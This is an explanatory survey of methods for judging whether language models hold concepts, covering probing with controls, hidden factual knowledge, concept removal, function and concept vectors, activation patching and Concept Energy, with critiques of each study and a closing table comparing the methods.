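*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, and longer if the probe has to memorise the labels.

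### Holmes

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 earlier probing studies and found that only three language models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks. Their own probing benchmark, *Holmes*, has 208 datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena. They used it to test 59 models by training linear probes on each model's last layer. The models encoded word forms and sentence structure better than meaning, reasoning or the organisation of longer texts.

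The average selectivity was 0.31. The average compression was 1.9, so the vectors roughly halved the number of bits needed for the labels. But the researchers calculated selectivity only for models of 10 to 200 million parameters. Selectivity may be lower for larger models, because they usually have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights to memorise with.

Probes identified the parts of speech of common words more reliably from the vectors of BERT, an early model with 110 million parameters, than from those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, while Llama 2, like most chat models, processes text from left to right. Waldis and colleagues conclude that left-to-right models lag behind in linguistic competence, and suggest that this is because their vector for each word doesn't reflect the words that follow.

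If that is the reason, the probe adds a task demand that partly explains the result. When a left-to-right model processes "love" at the start of a sentence, it has not yet processed the words that follow. The vector for "love" therefore can't show whether the word is a noun, as in "Love conquers all", or a verb, as in "Love your neighbour", but the vectors for later words might. A low score may only mean that the researchers looked for the information too early in the sentence.

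These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Prompts, probabilities and probes on the same sentences

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared three methods on the same minimal pairs. They took grammatical pairs from BLiMP and conceptual pairs from COMPS, along with similar material in Chinese and German. They tested the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B in three ways:

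- prompting: for grammar, ask which of two sentences is better and compare the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2";
- probabilities: check whether the acceptable sentence has the higher probability;
- probing: train a linear classifier on the vector of the last token to label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

Probing gave the highest scores and prompting the lowest. On syntax, the probes scored 97%, while prompting scored 56.1%, not far above chance. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to questions about grammar but hardly changed the probe scores. This suggests the training made the models better at answering such questions without teaching them much new grammar.

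He and colleagues suggest that the probe results could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence. This is too strong, because each probe was trained on labelled sentences of the same kind as those in its test, while the prompted models were given no such training. BLiMP's sentences also come from templates, so a probe may learn what distinguishes good from bad sentences in one template even if the vectors contain no general idea of grammar. A fairer comparison would give the prompted models the same labelled sentences, or test the probes on constructions absent from their training.

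The researchers did correct for what a probe can learn by itself. They trained a second probe on random vectors, one for each sentence, and adjusted the real probe's score *s* using the random one's score *r*:

corrected score = s × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

If s is 0.95 and r is 0.55, the corrected score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. But each new sentence gets a new random vector unrelated to its words, so the second probe can hardly beat 0.5 on unseen sentences, however regular the templates are. The correction will therefore usually be small and won't remove the advantage that templates give the real probe.

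Still, the study supports Hu and Levy's warning against concluding from a model's wrong answers that it doesn't know the grammar. The exact size of the gap between prompting and probing is much less informative.

### Hidden knowledge of facts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode more facts than they express. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher score:

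K = pairs ranked rightly / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal states, so the same definition covers both. Suppose the question is who wrote "The Origin of Species", and there are two right answers and three wrong ones. This makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. These scores are invented:

| Answer | Right or wrong | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
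| Charles Darwin | Right | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Darwin | Right | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Huxley | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Wallace | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Lyell | Wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Output probability ranks "Charles Darwin" above Wallace and Lyell, and "Darwin" above only Lyell, so K is 3/6 = 0.50. The probe score ranks "Charles Darwin" above all three wrong answers and "Darwin" above two, so K is 5/6 = 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 67%. Gekhman and colleagues call such a gap hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every score based on the model's output.

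The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Each model gave its most likely answer and then 1,000 more, drawn at random according to its probabilities. A different language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking and found it over 99% accurate. For 64% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

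They used three scores based on the model's output. The first two were the probability of the answer with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "correct". The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

The probe gave a higher K than any of the output scores for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer. The models could therefore often recognise a right answer that they were unlikely to write.

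For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared and that the right answer's probability was below 0.01.

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. It never wrote "Volvo Buses". The two right and four wrong answers formed eight right-wrong pairs. Output probability ranked three of them correctly, the model's own check five, and the probe all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065. If the probe had been used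 to judge each answer separately, with a threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected them all. K measures only the order of the answers, so a perfect K doesn't mean that the internal states clearly mark an answer as true.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' most likely answers to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

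*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar gap in multiple-choice tests. One probe predicted the right option and another predicted the option the model would choose, both from the model's internal states. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The internal states therefore contained information about the right answer even when the model was about to choose a different one.

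### Whether the probe adds the knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the linear probe can't have learned the tested facts from its training. But it may have learned what right answers tend to look like.

The probe's correct training examples were the model's most likely answers, kept only when they exactly matched the reference answers. The wrong examples came from sampling with much more randomness. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer names in their standard form. In the test, the correct answers that the researchers added came from the same database as the reference answers in training, so they probably had that form too. This matters most for the 9% of questions where the model never produced the correct answer, because the probe could rank it first only after the researchers had added it.

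Luck may also play a small part. In the Volvo example, a random order would put both right answers on top one time in 15. Most questions about marriages had far more candidates, about 200 on average by the study's counts, so luck would rarely put the right answers on top. Training the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder with little factual knowledge would be a useful control. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, the form of the answers would explain much of the result.

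*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used such a control in a test of logic. The researchers asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the rest contained one small change, such as a negation. The model's answer was always yes, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers then measured how often a probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe on the model's internal states reached 0.964 on kinds of argument absent from its training data, while a probe on vectors from a general text encoder reached only 0.642.

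The model's output was nearly as informative as the probe. "Yes" was always more probable than "no", but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this lead gave a score of 0.887. When the researchers required a larger lead before counting an answer as yes, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the lead scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989. An evaluator with access to the output probabilities could therefore have found most of the seemingly hidden knowledge without a probe.

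This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A bias towards "yes" raises the scores of all answers without changing their order, and Gekhman and colleagues compared only the order. Their output scores also included the model's own check of each answer. Logic puzzles and obscure marriages also test different kinds of knowledge, and the probe may add more for one than for the other.

Another result from Villuri and colleagues is a more serious challenge to probing in general. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In a four-billion-parameter model, the visible features scored 0.947 by the strict standard and the probe scored 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without looking inside the model. The short names in *Inside-Out* offer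 fewer such clues, but they may still offer some.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect anything specific to the model they read. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own vectors for the question or a different model's. The other model's vectors worked about as well for two of the three models tested on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Since the models agreed on about three-quarters or more of the questions, a probe could do well just by recognising which questions are hard.

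The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. A model's own vectors now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still had none in mathematics. This is modest evidence that a model's internal states carry information about its own memory for facts. However, that information is about whether the model will answer correctly, not which of several answers is right.

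The 2026 paper *On the Tip of the Tongue* supplies the first token of the right answer and has the model write the rest. This method uses no trained probe that could add knowledge, but the first token is itself a hint. As a control, the paper therefore also supplies first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. It also cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by encoding them. This suggests that the gap is not confined to the small models in *Inside-Out*.

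Together, these studies make it likely that models encode some facts they fail to produce. The 40% figure is less certain because it depends on which output scores the researchers compared with the probe, and part of it may reflect what the probe learned about the form of right answers.

### Comparing distances without a classifier

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) use no classifier in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, so there is no probe that could learn the concept. Their method, Concept Separation Curves, applies to sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector. It tests whether changing a sentence's meaning moves its vector further than rewording the sentence without changing its meaning.

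The researchers create up to three versions of each sentence by inserting the word "not" at a random place to change the meaning. They create up to three more by inserting an article such as "the" at a random place, which should leave the meaning about the same. For example, "giving orders" might become "not giving orders" or "giving the orders". Both changes add one word, so the number of added words can't explain a difference between them.

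They then compare each new vector *v* with the original vector *u* by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Over a whole collection of sentences, this gives one distribution of similarities for the articles and one for the negations. The overlap is the area that the two distributions share. With invented figures, it might look like this:

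| Similarity to the original | Share of article versions | Share of "not" versions | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to an overlap of 0.2. An overlap of 0 means the distributions of the two kinds of change are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Keuren and colleagues use smooth curves instead of four steps, but the principle is the same.

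In their best example, GroNLP, a Dutch version of BERT, had an overlap of only 0.0221 on 4,738 mostly short descriptions of job skills. Inserting "not" nearly always moved the vector further than inserting an article. The results varied greatly between methods and texts:

| Method | Dutch job skills | Short Dutch web texts | All Dutch web texts | All English web texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP | 0.0221 | 0.0861 | 0.2925 | 0.9449 |
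| LaBSE, a multilingual model | 0.1984 | 0.4632 | 0.5168 | 0.5635 |
| TF-IDF, a weighted word count | 0.2993 | 0.7684 | 0.9449 | 0.8614 |
| FastText, Dutch version | 0.6652 | 0.6825 | 0.7402 | 0.8692 |
| MPNET, an English model | 0.9756 | 0.9813 | 0.9874 | 0.9523 |

GroNLP's poor result in English is expected because its developers trained it on Dutch. But its overlap also rose from 0.0861 to 0.2925 when the Dutch web texts included longer sentences. One extra word changes a long sentence less than a short one, so the overlap depends on sentence length as well as the model.

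The result for TF-IDF is a bigger problem. This method only counts the words in a sentence and gives more weight to rare ones. It doesn't represent meaning, yet on the job skills it separated negations from articles better than FastText and MPNET did, probably because "not" is rarer than "the" in descriptions of skills and therefore gets more weight. A low overlap can thus result from word frequency alone. The evaluator could check this by also inserting a word that is as rare as "not" but hardly changes the meaning.

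The overlap also doesn't show which kind of edit moved the vector further. With FastText, inserting an article moved it further than inserting "not", the opposite of what should happen in a model that represents meaning. If this reversed pattern were strong enough, the overlap would be close to 0, which would look like an excellent result. Keuren and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, the curves need to be checked as well as the overlap.

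Random insertion often produces bad grammar. "She can the swim" is ungrammatical, while "She can not swim" is nearly normal English. In other places "not" is the odder insertion, as in "She fed not cats" compared with "She fed the cats". A vector may move because the sentence has become strange rather than because its meaning has changed. For the English texts, the researchers also used a procedure that produces more grammatical negations. The articles also aren't perfectly neutral, since "a bike" and "the bike" can mean different things.

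Negation is also only one kind of change in meaning. A model that responds strongly to "not" may still fail to distinguish "antonym" from "synonym". Keuren and colleagues considered replacing words with synonyms and antonyms, but the available Dutch and English lists covered too few of the words in their texts. To test a concept such as "Nash equilibrium", an evaluator would need pairs of equally small edits to a payoff table, where only one edit in each pair destroys the equilibrium. Designing these pairs would take much of the work the method is supposed to save.

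Finally, the distance between a model's internal states is a poor measure of what the model knows. Suppose a model represents each sentence with 768 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and uses only one of them to record whether the sentence is negated. Inserting "not" flips that number and leaves the rest unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is (767 − 1) / 768 = 0.997. Judged by distance, the model seems to ignore negation, but a probe that read this one number would always tell correctly whether a sentence is negated.

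## Testing whether a model uses the concept it encodes

If one number in a model's vectors records whether a sentence is negated, a probe can read it, but the model may not use it when generating text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes how this can happen. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the vectors to read, while the model's output layer fixes the direction that determines its choice between two answers. Suppose the first of two numbers in a vector is 3 for a plural subject and −3 for a singular one. If the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends only on the second number, and that number is unrelated to whether the subject is plural, the probe will always be right but the model will do no better than chance.

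*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this gap. On questions a model had answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer picked the right answer from about 50 candidates 73.9% of the time.

To test whether a model uses a concept it encodes, researchers change an internal state partway through the computation, let the model finish, and compare the output with the original. If the output changes when they alter the state along the concept's direction, but not when they alter it by the same amount along random directions, the model probably uses the concept.

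### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed concepts from BERT. They trained a linear probe and then subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the probe's direction. For a vector *h* and a direction *u* of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (u · h) u

If h is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The dot product u · h′ is zero, so the probe can no longer detect the concept. Other directions may still encode it, so the researchers trained a new probe on the modified vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label.

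A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. But removing this information just before BERT's output did not make the model worse at predicting words (94.2% accuracy after removal, 94.0% before). Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

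These accuracies are high because the word BERT had to predict was in its input. When the researchers hid the word, the pattern was similar: removing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, and removing information about where phrases begin lowered it by less than one. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers.

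Repeated removal can also destroy much more than the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with 45 finer part-of-speech labels. The original method needed 765 removal steps and lowered accuracy to 14.6%, but the same number of random removals lowered it to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. With two newer methods, which needed only one step per label, accuracy fell to 65.4% and 71.0%, while random removals left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but the removal method itself caused much of the damage in the original experiment.

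Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close brackets in the right order, a task for which researchers know exactly what a model needs. For example, if the bracket after "([{" is a closing one, it must be "}". Probes could detect how many brackets were open, but removing this information had almost no effect on accuracy. The models depended instead on attention heads, which pass information from one token to another. When the researchers blocked the link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

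These models may still use the number of open brackets, since further tests suggested that the attention heads draw on the same directions when they form the link. An intervention can have no effect at one point in the computation but have an effect at another. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count well from the objects' vectors in the final layer, even though replacing these vectors there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer, although probes could read little from them.

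### CALM and the definition of competence

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) makes intervention part of the definition of competence. In its framework, CALM, a model is competent at a task to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer and on no others. This definition accounts for shortcuts, since a model that relies on one will give different answers when researchers remove it from the model's internal states.

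The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on 14 relations between words, such as "is a", "part of", "made of" and "used for". The models filled in blanks, as in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the expected answer is "device". For each relation, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to detect from the final layer whether the relation held between the blank and a given word. They then shifted each number in the blank's vector by up to 0.1, in whichever direction made the probe less likely to detect the relation, and had the model compute its most probable words from the shifted vector.

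When the researchers remove "is a" from the laser sentence, a competent model's words should change. When they remove "used for" or any of the other 12 relations, the words should stay the same. The score averages the 14 results:

score = (share of words that change without the right relation + sum of the shares that stay the same without each of the other 13) / 14

BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. Davies and colleagues compared these scores with 1/14 (0.071), the score a model would get if every intervention changed all its words. They concluded that both models were partially competent.

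This baseline is too easy to beat. A model whose words never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, even though its answers didn't depend on the right relation. BERT's 0.381 implies that only 33–41% of its words stayed the same when the researchers removed a relation that should not have mattered. Either BERT relied heavily on irrelevant relations, or the shifts damaged more than one relation at a time. The average doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be better to report the effect of removing the right relation separately from that of removing the others.

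The link between competence and task performance is weak. For each relation, Davies and colleagues compared BERT's lead over RoBERTa in competence with its lead in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.508, with a p-value of 0.064, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a stronger correlation would have shown only that the models' differences in competence and accuracy go together, not that a model is most accurate on the relations where its competence is highest. Overall, each model was right about 31% of the time, although BERT scored higher on competence for 12 of the 14 relations.

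Both models are tiny by current standards, and CALM is more valuable for its definition than for these scores.

### Function vectors

Interventions can also add a concept. If a prompt contains the pairs "hot–cold" and "big–small" followed by "clean", a language model will usually infer the task from the examples and continue with "dirty". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. When researchers add the function vector for antonyms to a model's internal state while it processes "fast:", with no examples, the model tends to write "slow".

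Function vectors also worked in ordinary text that looked nothing like the original examples, so many researchers took them to represent the concept itself. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether the vector for a concept stays the same when the question format changes. It used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. The study ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

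### Finding the heads that drive the answer

The researchers used activation patching to find the heads that affect the answer. For antonyms, it works like this:

1. Run the model on clean prompts, such as "hot–cold, big–small, clean–?", and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "house–cold, eagle–small, clean–?", where the pairs no longer share a relation. Record the probability of "dirty".
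3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average from the clean prompts.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new probability of "dirty".

If the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.19, for example, the head has an effect of 0.15. The researchers repeated this measurement for every head and averaged the effects over the concepts and formats. Most heads had an effect close to zero. The researchers built the function vectors from the few heads with the largest effects.

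### Finding the heads that group prompts by concept

A second method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience and doesn't use the model's answers. For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They also made a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the similarities and this table.

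Here is a small invented example with four prompts and two heads:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Similarity in head P | Similarity in head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended; antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Category, open-ended; category, multiple choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Antonym, open-ended; category, open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, multiple choice; category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
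| Antonym, open-ended; category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, multiple choice; category, open-ended | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head P gives similar outputs for prompts with the same concept and scores 0.83, the maximum possible with so many ties. Head Q gives similar outputs for prompts in the same format and scores 0. The researchers added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the sums concept vectors.

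### Two sets of heads

The heads that drive the answers behaved more like head Q. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90. But function vectors for the same concept had a similarity close to 0 when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice, even when the multiple-choice prompts required a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors grouped the prompts by concept across all three formats, although the format still had some effect, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

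The two methods mostly selected different heads. The table shows how many heads appeared in both lists when the researchers took the top 5, 20 or 100 from each:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The longer lists are less distinct than the short ones, so the separation is clearest for the strongest heads. In the smaller Llama model, which has 1,024 heads, the two lists of 100 shared 28 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about ten.

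Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also recorded heads in one format and patched them into prompts in another. In all six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included none of the top five concept heads. Two of these tests are uninformative, because no head had an effect above 0.02 when patched from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts. The largest effect from multiple choice to open-ended English was 0.23. So the heads that drive the answers can carry useful information from one format to another, even though their outputs look very different across formats.

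The score for grouping by concept has a weakness too. A head could group the plural prompts together just because they contain many plural nouns, without representing the relation between singular and plural. The researchers could check this with prompts that contain the same words in mismatched pairs. A head that still grouped these prompts together would be responding to the words rather than the relation.

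### Steering and the "salty" example

To see whether the vectors could change what a model writes, the researchers built prompts that mixed two tasks. Some examples paired English words with their antonyms and others paired them with French translations, so the next word could belong to either task. After "salty", the larger Llama model gave 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to the model's internal state, using vectors taken from prompts in each of the three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability each time.

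| Source of the antonym vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards "su", presumably the start of the French antonym "sucré". The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector pushed it towards "sweet" each time.

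This example shows the method at its best because the researchers tuned the strength of the vectors on antonym prompts. Across all the concepts, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In another test, which used Spanish examples, a concept vector from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to produce the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). This suggests that the vector represents more than "English antonym".

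Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but rarely start one. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, added antonym vectors to prompts with no examples. The larger Llama model then gave the antonym 58% of the time with a function vector and 2% with a concept vector.

Changes of wording matter much less than a change from open-ended questions to multiple choice. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings per task. In one Llama model, vectors for antonyms, plurals and past tenses lost less than ten percentage points of accuracy when taken from one wording and applied to another. But instructions and examples for the same task produce function vectors from different, partly overlapping sets of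 attention heads, as Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

### What a task score measures inside the model

A multiple-choice test of antonyms is meant to show whether a model has the concept "antonym". Experiments by Opiełka and colleagues suggest that some attention heads represent such concepts in nearly the same way whatever the format, but that the test score mostly depends on other heads, whose outputs change with the format.

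Some of the heads that drive the answers also group prompts by concept when all the prompts are multiple choice. They seem to represent something like "antonym in multiple choice", which combines the concept an evaluator wants to measure with the skill that the format requires. A good score is still evidence that the model can find antonyms in that format, but not that it can do so in another.

In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. For example, a model may recognise that a prompt asks for an antonym without knowing the antonym of "goofy". The vectors represent the relation and not the answer, so the researchers' comparison to knowing the answer in an exam but not how to fill in the letters goes a little too far. An evaluator could use concept vectors to find out whether a model recognised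 the relation in a question it got wrong.

We do not yet know how much the concept heads contribute to ordinary answers. They might detect the relation and pass it to the heads that produce the answer, or they might be a backup that the model rarely uses. Activation patching replaces one head at a time, so it can miss concept heads that affect the answer only as a group. A more direct test would be to disable all the concept heads at once and see whether accuracy falls in every format.

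Failing to read an answer from a model's internal states doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Nadaf tried to read the right answers from intermediate layers using the model's own output layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this failed even though the function vector worked. A small neural network found the answer in 5 of those 10.

### Concept Energy

Interventions on a finished model don't show when or why it came to represent a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) proposes a measure called Concept Energy to track this during training. It captures how much of the gradient of the prediction error lies along the directions that a probe uses to read a concept. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to an internal vector would raise the error fastest.

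Let *s* be the concept's share of the total squared gradient, *k* the number of directions the probe uses, and *d* the number of numbers in each vector. Random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. The researchers calculate

E = log₂ (s / (k/d))

for a probe trained on the real labels and for one trained on random labels, and then subtract:

Concept Energy = E(real labels) − E(random labels)

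For example, a probe for 16 parts of speech uses 15 directions. In a vector of 1,024 numbers, 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions capture 11.7%, eight times the random share, E is 3. If the random-label probe's directions capture 2.9%, twice the random share, E is 1. Concept Energy is the difference, 2, so the next-word error is more sensitive to the concept's directions than memorised word labels would explain.

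Wang and colleagues applied this to two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from the first training step to step 143,000. They tested 12 properties, of which five were word statistics, such as how common a word is, four were about syntax and three were about meaning. In the smaller model, Concept Energy had its first clear peak before the probe's selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties. In the larger model, the peak came first for nine properties, at the same time for two and slightly later for one.

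Whether Concept Energy comes before the probe's score depends on how the timing is measured. Measured at its highest peak instead of its first, Concept Energy came earlier for eight properties in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Measured at the point where half of the total energy had accumulated, it came earlier for only four in each. So the concept's directions often begin to matter for prediction before a probe can read the concept well, but this is not a general law of how models learn. In about 45% of the curves for individual layers, Concept Energy peaked more than once, which a probe's steadily rising score would not show.

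The researchers also compared Concept Energy with the model's behaviour. In the smaller model, a probe for subject–verb agreement improved fastest at around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked at around step 357, too close together to tell which came first. The model's accuracy on the agreement pairs in BLiMP rose fastest later, at around step 1,414. This fits the finding in *Learning to Read Out* that Pythia's internal states recorded whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. However, a classifier given only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 93% for the probe, so much of the probe's early success may have come from that word.

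Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. The probe's directions may also carry other information correlated with the labels, and the prediction error may be sensitive to that information instead. An evaluator would still have to change the internal state and check whether the answers change.

### Which models and concepts researchers can test

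Outsiders can apply these methods only to models with open weights. Concept Energy also requires copies of the model saved throughout training, which few developers release. The largest model in these experiments has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The same heads, or even the same division between them, may not exist in current models that reason at length before answering.

The concepts are also simple. Most are relations between two words, with a single-word answer. To intervene on "Nash equilibrium", researchers would have to find where a model combines several payoffs, possibly over many tokens of written reasoning.

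Researchers also decide what counts as the concept when they label the prompts. A concept vector comes from the heads that best reproduce their grouping, but the model may group the prompts differently. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next" in the same way for weekdays, letters and positions in a row of symbols. No head scored above 0.16 for grouping these prompts by concept, compared with up to 0.75 for relations such as "antonym". Yet the larger Llama model correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about rows of symbols.

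The model may use a separate method for each kind of list, without any general idea of "next". Or it may have a general idea in a form that this analysis can't detect, because the analysis only measures how closely vectors point in the same direction. The model's results on letter puzzles favour the first explanation. It solved 35% of the puzzles with the normal alphabet and none after the researchers moved ten letters. But the failure could be partly due to the task, as Webb and colleagues argued about similar puzzles.

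## What each method costs and what it is good for

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a concept can rarely use every method, because some need access she doesn't have and others need more time or money than she can spend. The methods also tend to err in different directions, so her choice should depend on which mistake would do the most harm. In the table, a method "overstates" if its results suggest that a model knows more than it does.

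| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Likely error | Main cost | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benchmark score | Answers | No shortcuts, and full task skill | Either way | Low | "It succeeds this often at this task" |
| Score with a matched control | Answers | The same task skill in both tests, and a known guessing rate | Overstates if the main test has shortcuts | Writing a second test | "The format doesn't explain its failures" |
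| Equal practice | Fine-tuning | Practice teaches the task but not the concept | Overstates present knowledge | Computing | "After the same practice, it does better than that model" |
| Several tasks per concept | Answers | Each task is about as hard for every concept | Understates if one task is very demanding | Many items and repeats | "Its success carries over between these tasks" |
| Stated rules | Answers | The model uses the rule it states | Understates if it explains badly | Human graders | "It can state the intended rule" |
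| Sentence probabilities | Probabilities of supplied text | The texts differ only in the concept | Overstates if word patterns give the answer away | Designing the pairs | "It favours the right text in matched pairs" |
| Probes | Internal states | The probe hasn't learned the concept from its labels | Overstates | Labelled texts and controls | "Its vectors carry this information" |
| Interventions | Changing internal states | The change affects only the concept | Either way | Expert work on each model | "This state affects these answers" |

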